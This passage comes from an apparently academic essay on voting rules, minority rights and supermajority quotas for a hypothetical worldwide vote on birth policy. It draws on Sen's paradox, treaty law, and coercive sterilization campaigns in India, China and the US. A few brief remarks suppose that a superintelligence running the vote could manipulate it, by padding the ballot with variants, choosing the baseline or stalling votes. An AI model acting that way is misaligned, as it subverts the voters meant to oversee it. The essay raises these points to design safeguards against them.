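Several of these findings would apply to a worldwide vote without any machine learning. Cycles, clones and false voting come from people's preferences and the rule for counting them, so they can affect paper ballots too. Paper ballots can also lose information about how much people care. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. A referendum on option V that ended 50 to 50 would have the same ambiguity, although the two populations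 might call for very different policies. They report that under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart, which is a reason to ask voters for more than a single yes or no.

The failures to respect unanimous preferences do not apply to an ordinary count, because officials counting ballots don't have to predict anyone's views from general features. If everyone prefers N to C, no standard voting rule ranks C higher. But these failures could recur if a superintelligence surveyed a sample of people and used a model to estimate how the rest would vote. The exact distortion figures also don't apply to an ordinary count, since they depend on the Bradley-Terry formula.

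A language model can also avoid some conflicts that a world policy can't, by giving different people different answers or describing several views in one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest building several AI systems for groups that disagree, though they warn that this could divide people needlessly and that the systems might come into conflict. Option V could also vary by region, with payments only in the regions that want them. This would leave fewer people living under a policy they voted against, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks too many children are born worldwide, or someone who thinks paying poor people not to have children is wrong wherever it happens.

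## Reproductive choices that a majority may not override

Any of these counting rules can let strangers decide how many children a family has. In the running example, 65 percent of voters prefer a binding cap (option C) to no intervention (option N). If the cap wins, the other 35 percent must live under it, even if the count is fair. Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill called this danger the tyranny of the majority. The usual safeguard is a protected sphere of choices that are kept off the ballot.

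Protecting some choices from majority vote means giving up equal treatment of voters, which is part of what makes majority rule attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May, which shows that with two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A woman's right to decide about her own pregnancy deliberately treats voters differently, because only her view counts on that question.

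Giving her extra votes would not protect her in the same way. The encyclopedia also reports Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's result that weighting votes in proportion to people's stakes produces the largest total benefit. Suppose a woman's stake in having a child is 1,000, and each of 5 billion other adults objects with a stake of one thousandth. Their stakes add up to 5 million, so she loses by 5,000 to 1. In a world electorate, even faint disapproval can outweigh a person's stake in the most important decision of her life, unless a right prevents that disapproval from being counted.

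### Sen's liberal paradox

Even very limited rights can conflict with unanimity. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no rule can meet three conditions together. The first two, unrestricted domain and weak Pareto (respect for unanimous preferences), come from Arrow. The third, minimal liberalism, requires that at least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference prevails, such as whether their walls are pink or white.

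To see why, suppose option C is in force and a village has one birth permit left. Either Ana has a child (*a*), or Ben and his wife have one (*b*), or neither family does (*n*). Ana wants no more children, but she thinks Ben is a terrible father and would rather use the permit herself than let him have it. Ben thinks the village needs children. He would prefer that Ana have one, but he would rather have one himself than waste the permit.

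| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | *n* | *a* | *b* |
| Ben | *a* | *b* | *n* |

Outcomes *n* and *a* differ only in whether Ana has a child, so her right puts *n* above *a*. Outcomes *b* and *n* differ only in whether Ben has one, so his right puts *b* above *n*. Both of them prefer *a* to *b*, so unanimity puts *a* above *b*, which completes a cycle. If the village chooses *a*, it violates Ana's right, and if it chooses *n*, it violates Ben's. If it chooses *b*, it overrides their shared preference for *a* over *b*.

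Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, points out that Sen's proof does not need Arrow's independence condition or a full collective ranking, so Sen's theorem still applies to rules that avoid Arrow's by giving those up. Mishra also applies Sen's theorem to AI systems that developers train on many people's feedback, and concludes that no democratic training process can respect every user's private preferences. This conclusion is too strong. Sen showed that no rule can satisfy both rights and unanimity for every possible set of rankings, but both can be satisfied for many sets, including the one in Mishra's own example. In that example, one trainer ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 and another ranks them 2, 3, 1. The order 2, 3, 1 respects both trainers' rights and everything they agree on.

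The paradox arises only when people care a great deal about one another's private lives. Ana's attitude is fairly common when it comes to births, since communities that fear being outnumbered sometimes urge their members to have more children than they want. Ben's attitude is rarer, so the paradox is possible in a vote on births but probably a smaller danger than an ordinary majority that wants to restrict a minority.

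### Rights as limits on the vote

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen was wrong to use rights to rank outcomes. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, Nozick writes that rights instead "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made". Ana uses her right by having no child, which rules out *a*. Ben uses his by having one, which rules out *n*. Only *b* remains, so the village has nothing to vote on. On this view, families in a worldwide vote would decide about births, and the electorate would decide about schools, pensions and whatever else those decisions left open.

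Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with what people mean by a right. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell their example. Two men each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first likes the shirts to match and the second likes them to differ, but neither knows what the other wants. Each chooses the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad, and both end up in white. The second man would rather have worn blue while the first wore white, so on Sen's definition the result violates his right, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

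On the alternative account, a right is part of a "game form", a description of what each person may do and what others may not do to them. Ana may have a child or not, and nobody may force or punish her, whatever the outcome. Pattanaik and Xu also note that when two people want the only copy of a book, someone has to allocate it, which is quite different from leaving each person free to choose. The last birth permit also has to be allocated, because the cap has already taken away the freedom that the right was supposed to protect.

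Under the game form, Ana and Ben can still end up at *b* when both prefer *a*. Without the cap, both families could have a child, which Ben might like best and Ana least. Ana then prefers not to have a child whatever Ben does, and Ben prefers to have one whatever Ana does, which leads to *b*. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. Nozick's account has the same drawback. It seems worth accepting, because forcing *a* would mean making Ana bear a child.

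Pattanaik and Xu raise another difficulty, which is that many rights depend on motive. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion, and a list of permitted actions cannot express this unless it refers to reasons. The same applies to pregnancy. A superintelligence that controlled loans, housing and jobs could penalize large families through thousands of decisions, each permissible on its own. A right against such penalties would offer little protection unless someone could find out why the system made those decisions.

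### Waiving rights and discounting preferences

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. If Ana uses her right to choose *n* over *a*, Ben will use his right and the result will be *b*, the outcome she likes least. So she has reason to waive her right and accept *a*, which Ben likes best. This removes the cycle, but Ana has a child she does not want in order to stop Ben from having one.

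Schwartz, in *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, prefers property and trade. His title refers to Sen's original example, in which a prude and a lewd man disagree about who should read D. H. Lawrence's novel. Schwartz argues that the puzzle goes away once one of them owns the only copy, because the other can buy it. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a similar market for births, in which people could buy and sell licenses to have children. Trade works better for books than for births, because if Ben took Ana's money and his wife then became pregnant, somebody would have to cancel the sale or enforce it on her body. Poor families would also be the most likely to sell.

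Another response is to discount preferences about other people's lives. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) distinguishes what people prefer from what affects their welfare, and calls one state of society a "liberal successor" of another if some group prefers the change and it lowers nobody else's welfare. Moving from *n* to *b* could meet this test even though Ana objects, because Ben wants the child and Ana may be no worse off. If her dislike of Ben's parenting does not count, their preference for *a* over *b* no longer counts as unanimous, and *b* can stand.

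This reply seems right in principle, but it's hard to apply to ballots. A voter who supports a cap because her children's school is overcrowded casts the same vote as one who supports it because he dislikes the religion of the families who fill the school. Somebody would have to separate concerns about welfare from meddling, and if the system did it, it could discount any inconvenient objections.

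Schwartz quotes Sen as saying that the eventual guarantee of freedom lies in "developing values and preferences that respect each other's privacy and personal choices". Sen did not expect a voting rule to solve the problem. Sen (1996) later wrote in *Rights* that the paradox could also change how we interpret preference and unanimity. Ana might prefer *a* to *b* and still not want anyone to act on that preference. But a protected sphere matters most where people lack such restraint.

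*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination also faces a version of this paradox. To guarantee both Ana's and Ben's independence, a state could still have to reject something they both wanted.

### The right to decide in international law

In 1968, governments at a United Nations conference on human rights adopted the Tehran Proclamation, which declared that parents have a basic right to determine the number and spacing of their children "freely and responsibly". The proclamation carries political weight, but it is not a treaty and creates no legal duty by itself.

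The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, binds the 189 states that are party to it. Article 16 requires them to ensure that men and women have the same rights to decide freely and responsibly on the number and spacing of their children, and to have access to the information, education and means they need to use those rights. Since the article is about equality, a government might argue that a cap on the number of children complies if it applies equally to men and women. The committee that monitors the convention went further in 1994, stating that neither a spouse nor a government may limit a person's decision whether to have children. The committee's recommendations are influential, but states dispute whether they have to follow them.

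The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to found a family. Its monitoring committee said in 1990 that family planning policies must not be compulsory. This comes closer to ruling out option C, although China, for instance, has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

At the Cairo population conference in 1994, 179 governments adopted a Programme of Action that extended to "all couples and individuals" the right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have, and included in it freedom from coercion and violence. They encouraged governments to use education and voluntary measures instead of incentives and disincentives, which counts somewhat against option V, the voluntary payments. They also asked people to consider their existing and future children and their community, so a government that wants fewer births can still appeal to the word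 "responsibly". Like the Tehran Proclamation, the programme is not legally binding.

Pattanaik and Xu distinguish negative rights, which forbid others to do certain things, from positive rights, which require others to provide something. CEDAW contains both. A government violates a negative right if it sterilizes a woman against her will, and may violate a positive right if it leaves her without contraception. Positive rights cost money, so an electorate would still have to vote on budgets.

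These agreements apply to states. Neither a superintelligence nor a world electorate is a party to them, and a majority of that electorate might claim more authority than the diplomats who drafted the treaties. The rules of the vote would therefore have to include a protected sphere. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) examines rights that every member of a community agrees to in a constitution. Such rights can still produce a paradox like Sen's, but if the drafters chose the right actions to protect, it would seldom occur and would do little harm when it did. Billions of people would not agree unanimously on a constitution, so somebody would have to defend it to those who rejected it.

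### Coercion by governments

A voluntary program can easily become compulsory, as India's sterilization program did between 1975 and 1977. Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in June 1975, jailed its opponents and postponed elections. The Shah Commission, which the next government appointed to investigate, counted about 10.7 million sterilizations in two years, against a target of 6.7 million. It recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people.

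Most of this happened without a law ordering anyone to accept sterilization. The legislature of Maharashtra passed a bill to make it compulsory after three children, but the bill never took effect. The government paid people who had the operation and gave officials quotas to fill, and officials withheld salaries, licenses or loans from those who refused. The program's formal rules looked more like option V than option C. In March 1977, voters removed the government, and sterilizations fell below a million the following year. People had many other reasons to vote against the emergency, but the election gave them a way to stop the program.

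In 1980, the year it ratified CEDAW, China's government launched its one-child policy nationwide without a popular vote. The policy lasted until the end of 2015. Many rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, and ethnic minorities had looser limits. Officials enforced the policy with fines, compulsory contraception, sterilization and abortion. China's health statistics record more than 20 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions in 1983 alone, though they do not show how many were forced. Many parents wanted a son, and by the 2010 census there were about 118 newborn boys for every 100 newborn girls.

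Chinese officials have credited the one-child policy with preventing 400 million births. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang dispute this, because most of the fall in fertility came before the policy. Chinese women had an average of almost six children in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, so it is unclear how much the coercion achieved. After the state allowed two children in 2016 and three in 2021, births rose briefly and then kept falling, which suggests that removing a cap may not undo its effects.

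In both countries the government coerced people without asking an electorate, so neither case shows what a majority would do. The United States provides better evidence. During the twentieth century, elected legislatures in more than thirty states passed laws under which officials sterilized over 60,000 people, many of them in institutions for people with mental illness or disabilities. The victims were too few to win an election, and the Supreme Court, which might have protected them, upheld Virginia's law in 1927 by eight votes to one.

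### National votes on reproduction

Several democracies have voted directly on reproduction:

| Vote | Question | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1983 | Recognize an equal right to life of the unborn in the constitution | 66.9% |
| Ireland, 2018 | Remove that provision and let parliament regulate abortion | 66.4% |
| Italy, 2005 | Repeal parts of a strict law on assisted reproduction (four questions) | 77% to 89% |
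| Switzerland, 2015 | Change the constitution so that parliament could allow embryo testing | 61.9% |
| Switzerland, 2016 | Accept the law allowing the tests | 62.4% |

In 2018, Irish voters reversed their 1983 decision on abortion by almost the same margin. The electorate had changed, since anyone younger than about 53 had been too young to vote in 1983. Between the two votes, the government convened a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a judge. In 2017, 64 percent of its voting members favored allowing abortion for any reason, mostly with a time limit. The referendum result was close to this figure, but that does not prove that the assembly persuaded anyone, since it may have only found out what the country already thought before politicians did.

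In 1983 the majority thought it was creating a protected sphere for the fetus, not invading one. Many voters on the other side believed that the protected sphere belonged to the pregnant woman. Both sides wanted to protect something from later majorities, but they disagreed about whose life or body it should be.

The Italian vote failed even though large majorities of those who voted supported repeal, because only about a quarter of the electorate took part and the constitution requires half. Catholic bishops had urged people to stay at home. Even the most popular proposal had the support of only about 23 percent of eligible voters. Staying at home was a better tactic for opponents than voting no, and nobody can tell from the turnout how many people abstained on principle and how many did not care. The Constitutional Court later struck down several of the restrictions, including the three-embryo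 limit in 2009 and the ban on donor eggs and sperm in 2014.

Swiss voters voted first on a principle and then on a law. The 2016 law let couples with a serious hereditary disease, and others using in vitro fertilization, have embryos tested before implantation, but it did not require anyone to use the tests. A worldwide vote could reasonably follow this model by setting general limits first and then their details, although the Swiss could rely on an existing parliament and courts.

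These votes show that electorates can decide painful questions about reproduction peacefully and can change their minds. They give little evidence of whether people would vote to cap the number of children, since none of them was about such a limit and four of the five were about whether to loosen a restriction. They also took place in rich democracies with settled voter rolls and rules for campaigning, which a world electorate would not have.

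The losers could also go to another country, unlike the losers of a worldwide vote. Between 1980 and 2016, more than 160,000 women who had abortions in England and Wales gave Irish addresses. Italians traveled to Spain and elsewhere for treatments that Italian law prohibited. Travel made the restrictions less harmful, at least for people who could afford it, and may have made them easier for everyone else to tolerate.

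### Whether a protected sphere imposes one culture's values

A critic might say that an individual right over births is a liberal Western idea, and that a world rule based on it would override people who see children as a matter for the family, the community or God. This objection has some support. Many states have entered reservations to Article 16 of CEDAW, often on religious grounds, and the Holy See and several governments recorded objections to parts of the Cairo programme.

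Defenders can reply that a protected sphere does not require anybody to live by liberal values. A couple who believe that God decides how many children they have can act on that belief, and a couple who want none can use contraception. Option C would stop the first couple, and a majority that banned contraception would stop the second. The history is also less one-sided than the critic suggests, because Western governments, foundations and the World Bank had pressed India to reduce births for years before the emergency. The villagers who hid from the sterilization teams could object to them without relying on a Western theory.

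*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) suggests another way to reduce the imposition, which is for AI systems to follow only clearly established social preferences. It gives human rights as an example of wide agreement. Where society has no settled view, the system would get no guidance from social norms. On births, a rule against forced sterilization might qualify, but a rule about payments probably would not. However, the governments that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did not ask their people to vote on it, so their agreement is only indirect evidence of agreement among people.

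The reply works less well inside the family. If a husband wants a fourth child and his wife does not, a rule that leaves the decision to "the family" may in practice leave it to him. The wording changed from "parents" in Tehran to "couples and individuals" in Cairo, which still leaves open who decides when a couple disagrees. Giving the woman the final say over her own pregnancy takes a side against some traditions. The best reason for it is that she is the one who would be pregnant, and people in any tradition can understand that even if they don't accept it.

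Letting people make their own reproductive choices also assumes agreement about who counts as another person. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child will not accept "let each person decide" any more than they would for other killings. Metzinger's system would object to birth on similar grounds, because it concludes that birth harms the person created. A protected sphere is fairer than option C to most people who disagree about how many children to have, but it cannot be equally fair to those who think that having or not having a child wrongs a third party.

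### When births become other people's business

Every birth affects other people a little. A new child takes a place at school, uses water and adds to emissions, and may later pay for her neighbors' pensions. If any effect on others were enough to end a choice's protection, no reproductive choice would be protected. Even Mill, a leading defender of individual liberty, wrote in *On Liberty* that a state may forbid couples to marry if they can't show that they can support a family. His principle of preventing harm to others evidently leaves a lot of room for judgment.

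A stricter test would require that the harm be serious, that births cause it, and that nothing less intrusive would prevent it. Suppose an island has 9,900 people and enough fresh water for 10,000. If the population grows 1 percent a year, it will reach the limit in about a year, so the islanders have a real common problem. But they could build a desalination plant, ration water or help people leave before they restricted anyone's family. If those measures failed, they would have a stronger case for payments, and perhaps eventually for limits, than people who merely disliked crowds.

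Climate change, though a worldwide problem, is a poor argument for a worldwide cap on family size. The average American emits roughly 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the average person in Niger about 0.1 tonnes. A cap of two children would restrict far more families in Niger, where women have about six children each, but prevent very little pollution there. A vote on emissions would address the harm more directly. The UN's 2024 projections also have the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s without any cap, which makes it harder to claim that nothing milder could work.

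The islanders' response to their water shortage does not need a worldwide vote either. They know the island and would live with the result. Under the all-affected principle, outsiders would get a say only if the decision affected them, for example by sending thousands of people to their country. Most questions about schools, clinics and child benefits can also be settled without a worldwide vote. One is needed only if a decision has worldwide effects or if local policies would defeat one another.

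But local voters can be tyrannical too. American sterilization laws were state laws, and people in a small community may find it harder to resist their neighbors than a distant government. The rule against forcing anyone to have a child, or not to have one, would therefore have to apply everywhere, including on the island. The islanders would still decide for themselves about the water and the school.

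## How much agreement should be needed to act or to stop

Any question put to a vote needs a quota that can be reached, unlike a right that no majority may override, which works like a quota that nobody can reach. The political scientist Rae (1969) points out in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* that people usually consider only three rules: "everyone", "most of us" and "anyone". A committee of *n* people has *n* possible rules, since it could require any number of votes from one to *n* to impose a policy.

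### The case for a simple majority

May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Suppose 50 people vote for option V (voluntary incentives) and 50 for option N (no intervention). If everyone switched sides, the totals would still be 50 and 50, so treating all voters alike requires the same result as before. Treating both options alike requires the opposite result. Only a tie meets both requirements. Changing one vote from N to V must then break the tie, so V wins with 51 votes or more.

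Every supermajority rule therefore breaks one of May's conditions. If V needs two thirds of the votes and N wins otherwise, the rule favors N. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can be justifiable when one side has a presumption in its favor, as a defendant does in a jury trial. A rule could instead require two thirds for either option and choose neither if both fall short. But babies would still be born during the deadlock, so in practice N would win.

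Rae proposed another argument for majority rule, and Taylor (1969) gave the proof in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Suppose the members of a committee do not know what they will want in future and will vote independently. Simple majority is then the only rule that minimizes a typical member's chance of supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes. In a committee of five whose members are each equally likely to vote yes or no, a member gets her way 69 percent of the time under simple majority, 62.5 percent if a motion needs four votes, and 53 percent if it needs all five.

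This advantage almost disappears in a world electorate. If five billion people voted as if by tossing coins, each would get her way 50.0006 percent of the time under majority rule and almost exactly 50 percent under unanimity. Majority rule does better when opinion leans one way. If 60 percent want V, majority rule satisfies 60 percent of people and unanimity satisfies 40. However, Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find that although majority rule maximizes expected welfare in many choices between two options, another rule can sometimes be better for everyone when preferences are correlated.

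The Rae-Taylor theorem also assumes that an unwanted action is no worse than an unwanted failure to act. Rae observes that a conservative would probably give unwanted change more weight. Suppose each opponent loses *k* times as much if a policy goes ahead as each supporter loses if it does not. If a share *x* of people support the policy, adopting it does more good than harm when *x* is greater than *k*(1 − *x*). The right quota is therefore *k*/(1 + *k*), which is one half if *k* is 1, 60 percent if *k* is 1.5 and 90 percent if *k* is 9.

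For V, 1.5 might be about right, since people can refuse the payments but some would feel pressure to accept. For option C, a binding cap, even 9 may be too low, because the losers would include people who never have a child they badly want. Both numbers are guesses. Metzinger's system would reject this calculation because the calculation leaves out the people the system believes suffer by being born.

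### The cost of reaching agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) ask which quota a rational, self-interested person would choose for a whole class of future decisions. A higher quota reduces the harm she can expect from decisions others impose on her, and unanimity removes it because she can block any proposal. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement also rise with the quota, and they rise steeply near unanimity, when every voter can hold out for the entire benefit of a deal. She should choose the quota that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

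They draw curves without giving a formula, but a simple one illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose that at quota *q* the expected cost of harmful decisions is *a*(1 − *q*) and the cost of reaching agreement is *bq*/(1 − *q*), which becomes infinite at unanimity. The total cost is smallest when 1 − *q* equals √(*b*/*a*), so the best quota is 50 percent if *a* is 4 times *b* and 90 percent if *a* is 100 times *b*.

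Buchanan and Tullock therefore recommend different quotas for different subjects. A simple majority might do for schools or fire safety, but people would want near-unanimity for decisions that alter established human or property rights. Without that protection, they might rationally prefer to leave such matters to private choice, even though other people's private choices also do them some harm. So a purely selfish person would have a reason to keep family size from being put to a vote.

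Rae doubts that anyone can add the two costs on a single scale. The bargaining would also be different in a world electorate, where organized blocs would hold out instead of individual voters. India has about 18 percent of the world's people, so with a 90 percent quota, anyone who controlled a little over half of India's votes could block a proposal and demand concessions in return for letting it through.

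The same quota can also be much stricter in a large electorate than in a small one. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the US Constitution has become harder to amend because the bodies that vote on amendments have grown while the required fractions have stayed the same. If each member voted by tossing a coin, for example, the chance of at least two thirds voting yes would be 50 percent in a group of 3, 25 percent in a group of 9, and less than 0.1 percent in a group of 99. Among billions of voters, chance would have almost no effect, and a proposal would reach two thirds only if support were really that high.

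### Quotas that prevent cycles

A quota above (*m* − 1)/*m*, where *m* is the number of options, also rules out a voting cycle like the one among N, V and C. Suppose there were a cycle under such a quota. Each option in it would beat the next with more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the vote, so fewer than 1/*m* of voters would disagree with any one step. A cycle has at most *m* steps, so the voters who disagree with at least one step would make up less than the whole electorate. At least one voter would therefore agree with every step. With three options, that voter might prefer N to V, V to C and C to N, which no consistent ranking allows.

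No lower quota works for every electorate, because if voters divide equally among the *m* rotations of a single ranking, each option beats the next with exactly (*m* − 1)/*m* of the vote (MacIver, 2017, *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*). Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proves that some option is sure to be unbeaten only if the quota is above this level. He also proves a similar result for policies with adjustable parts. With two such parts and suitably smooth preferences, the quota must exceed two thirds. In the earlier example of three regions dividing $90 billion, every step won exactly two thirds of the vote, so a slightly higher quota would have kept the original equal split.

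For three options, the threshold is again two thirds. In the electorate that divides 35, 33 and 32, with a quota just above two thirds, C no longer beats N, because only 65 percent prefer C, and this breaks the cycle. N still beats V with 67 percent, and V still beats C with 68, so N is the only unbeaten option. With a quota above 68 percent, the world keeps whichever policy it already has, even if that is the cap.

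The threshold also rises with the number of options, to 90 percent for ten and 99.9 percent for a thousand. A superintelligence that wrote the ballot could defeat the safeguard by adding versions of V.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, show that requiring a 64 percent majority prevents cycles, however many options there are, under two assumptions. Roughly, each voter must judge policies by their distance from her own ideal, and the voters' ideals must cluster around a center instead of forming separate camps. No rival can then win 64 percent of the vote against the policy at the average of everyone's ideals. A line (or a plane, if there are more dimensions) separates any rival's supporters from that average, and when ideals are spread in this way, the supporters' side holds at most about 63.2 percent of voters.

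The running example doesn't meet these assumptions. Its voters form three camps, and the cycle remains under a 64 percent rule because all three majorities are larger than that. Opinion on births might well form camps too, since a person who thinks contraception is a sin and a person who thinks birth is a harm have little middle ground. The 64 percent rule seems safer for setting the size of a payment than for choosing among N, V and C.

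### Less agreement to stop than to act

So far, one quota has applied to every change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that stopping something should take less agreement than doing it. He was describing a system that would estimate what people would want on reflection rather than count their ballots, but voters could adopt the same principle. Preventing a narrow range of outcomes would need relatively little consensus, while steering humanity into a particular future would need more, and the more specific that future, the more consensus required. He imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

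The encyclopedia article *Majority Rule* describes a much older precedent. Unanimity was once the ideal for taking action, though people sometimes reached it by shouting down or threatening dissenters. People also commonly accepted that nobody could act against the expressed wishes of a majority.

Requiring less agreement to stop than to act makes most sense when people are stopping something narrow. Forbidding a one-child cap leaves thousands of other policies available, while imposing one rules out nearly all of them. But if a small minority can veto V and C separately, and N is the only option left, that minority has effectively chosen N for the world.

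By the end of the essay, Yudkowsky no longer wanted the rule fixed in the system's starting design and saw it only as a possible feature of a good future society. He thought it could create too much inertia, because people who must compromise on everything can hardly ever agree to drop the requirement to compromise.

Quotas have the same difficulty when people vote on the quota itself. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a quota self-stable if no other quota could defeat it in a vote that uses the existing quota, and show that a self-stable quota may not exist. Suppose a cap on births needs 90 percent, but a simple majority may change that number. Then 51 percent could lower the quota and then impose the cap. If lowering the quota also needs 90 percent, 11 percent of people can preserve it forever. The second rule is probably better for C, because the people it blocks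 still control their own families.

### A veto rule and a permission rule

Suppose people settle on the weights suggested above, 1.5 for V and 9 for C. Under a permission rule, V would go ahead only if more than 60 percent of eligible voters supported it, and C only if more than 90 percent did. Under a veto rule, V would go ahead unless more than 40 percent opposed it, and C unless more than 10 percent did. Here is what would happen to each policy if it received the vote shares on the left:

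| For / against / not voting | V, permission | V, veto | C, permission | C, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 / 8 / 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stopped | Stopped |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | Stopped | Goes ahead | Stopped | Stopped |
| 30 / 8 / 62 | Stopped | Goes ahead | Stopped | Goes ahead |

When everyone votes, the two kinds of rule agree, because support above 60 percent is the same as opposition below 40. But in the last row, where most people do not vote, the veto rule allows a binding cap that only 30 percent of people voted for, even though a tenth of the electorate is enough to stop it. If C is on the ballot at all, it should need permission. For V, a reasonable compromise would be to require permission at the start and then let 40 percent of voters end the payments at any later vote.

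### When doing nothing does harm

The main objection to high quotas is that they favor the status quo, which may be harmful. As Rae notes, every rule stricter than simple majority allows a minority that votes no to defeat a majority that votes yes. A high quota therefore protects minorities who like the status quo, but it can stop minorities who suffer under it from changing it. For decades, Southern senators in the United States used the supermajority needed to end debate to block civil rights bills.

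Part of the answer is to require a high quota for restricting people, not for every change. Suppose a cap is already in force at the first worldwide vote. If any change needs 90 percent, 11 percent of voters can keep the cap. If only imposing a cap needs 90 percent, and 10 percent can lift one, the rule protects families whichever policy came first. Offering something that people may refuse, such as a treatment that makes childbirth safer, restricts nobody and could go ahead with a low quota or without a vote.

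This does not answer Metzinger's system, which would count every year under N as a catastrophe. The reply has to be a presumption like the one in a criminal trial. If voters stop a couple from having a child, nearly everyone can recognize the couple's loss, whereas the harm to the child depends on a premise that most people reject. People who accept that premise will rightly object that the presumption isn't neutral.

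Any rule that separates acting from stopping also needs a definition of inaction, which is hard to give once a system already runs clinics, benefits or medical research. Suppose it pays every family $1,000 a year for each child and proposes to stop paying for third children. If the baseline is what it did last year, this is a new measure that discourages births and needs permission. If the baseline is paying nobody, the system is only doing less. Or suppose it can work on either infertility or malaria and chooses malaria. It hasn't interfered with any family, but infertile couples may have fewer children than if it had worked on infertility.

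Whoever picks the baseline can therefore turn a permission vote into a veto vote without changing the policy, so the system should not pick it. People could write down the existing services before the first vote and treat any cut to them as an action. They could also require permission for any decision expected to change a country's births by more than 1 percent, whether or not the system called it an action. This rule would cover the malaria decision if its effect on births were large enough, but it depends on a forecast that might come from the system itself.

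### Turnout quorums

Many referendum laws require a minimum turnout to prevent a small, committed group from deciding for everyone. Suppose a permission vote on V needs a majority of the votes cast and a turnout of at least 50 percent. If 40 percent of eligible voters support V and 15 percent oppose it, and all of them vote, turnout is 55 percent and V passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 40 percent and V fails. Opponents can therefore defeat a proposal by not voting, as happened in Italy in 2005.

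Under a 50 percent turnout quorum, opponents can defeat a proposal by not voting whenever its supporters are fewer than half of all eligible voters. The quorum can therefore turn a requirement for a majority of those who vote into a requirement for a majority of everyone eligible. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, observes that theorists usually compare majorities with supermajorities and submajorities. Whether to count the share among those voting or among everyone eligible is a separate choice, and it can matter just as much.

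A boycott also weakens the secret ballot. If opponents stay home, anyone seen at a polling station is probably a supporter. Under an intimidating government, people might be afraid to be seen voting, which would keep turnout down even if V were popular.

In a veto vote, the incentive is reversed. Suppose 40 percent want to stop V, 15 percent want it to go ahead, and a veto is valid only if turnout reaches 50 percent. V's supporters can defeat the veto by staying home, because turnout then falls to 40 percent. A turnout quorum therefore weakens the protection that a veto is meant to give the public against the system's plans.

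A better rule would require a minimum share of eligible voters to vote yes, instead of a minimum turnout. If V needed more yes votes than no votes, and yes votes from at least 30 percent of eligible voters, it would pass in the example whether or not its opponents voted. Opponents would have no reason to stay away, because a no vote could never help V pass. The 90 percent rule for a permission vote on C already works this way, because only yes votes count toward the quota.

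### Repeat votes, expiry and reversibility

Organizers who can repeat a permission vote as often as they like may eventually get the answer they want. Suppose a proposal has a 20 percent chance of winning any one vote, because of bad weather, a scandal or a misleading campaign. If the results are independent, its chance of winning at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Requiring it to win two votes in a row, some years apart, would cut its chance to 4 percent for each pair of votes.

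Waiting for enough agreement also does harm. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that keeps voting until one side reaches the required supermajority, while the delay hurts everyone. Compared with simple majority, a supermajority rule shifts power from the median voter to people with more extreme views. This has some benefit, because simple majority ignores how strongly people feel, which Kwiek finds inefficient. But a superintelligence could presumably wait longer than any human faction, so it should not be able to prolong the voting.

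Rae quotes Rousseau's advice that the more urgent a matter is, the smaller the winning margin may be. The danger is that someone will invent an emergency. A safer version would let a narrow majority approve an urgent measure for a short time and require the full quota to extend it. Few questions about births are urgent enough to need this exception.

An expiry date requires supporters to win another vote to keep a policy. Suppose 62 percent approve V for five years, and support then slips to 55 percent. V survives if it continues until a supermajority repeals it, but ends if it expires unless 60 percent renew it. With an expiry date, the policy stops if nobody acts, which suits V because people can withdraw the payments without undoing much else.

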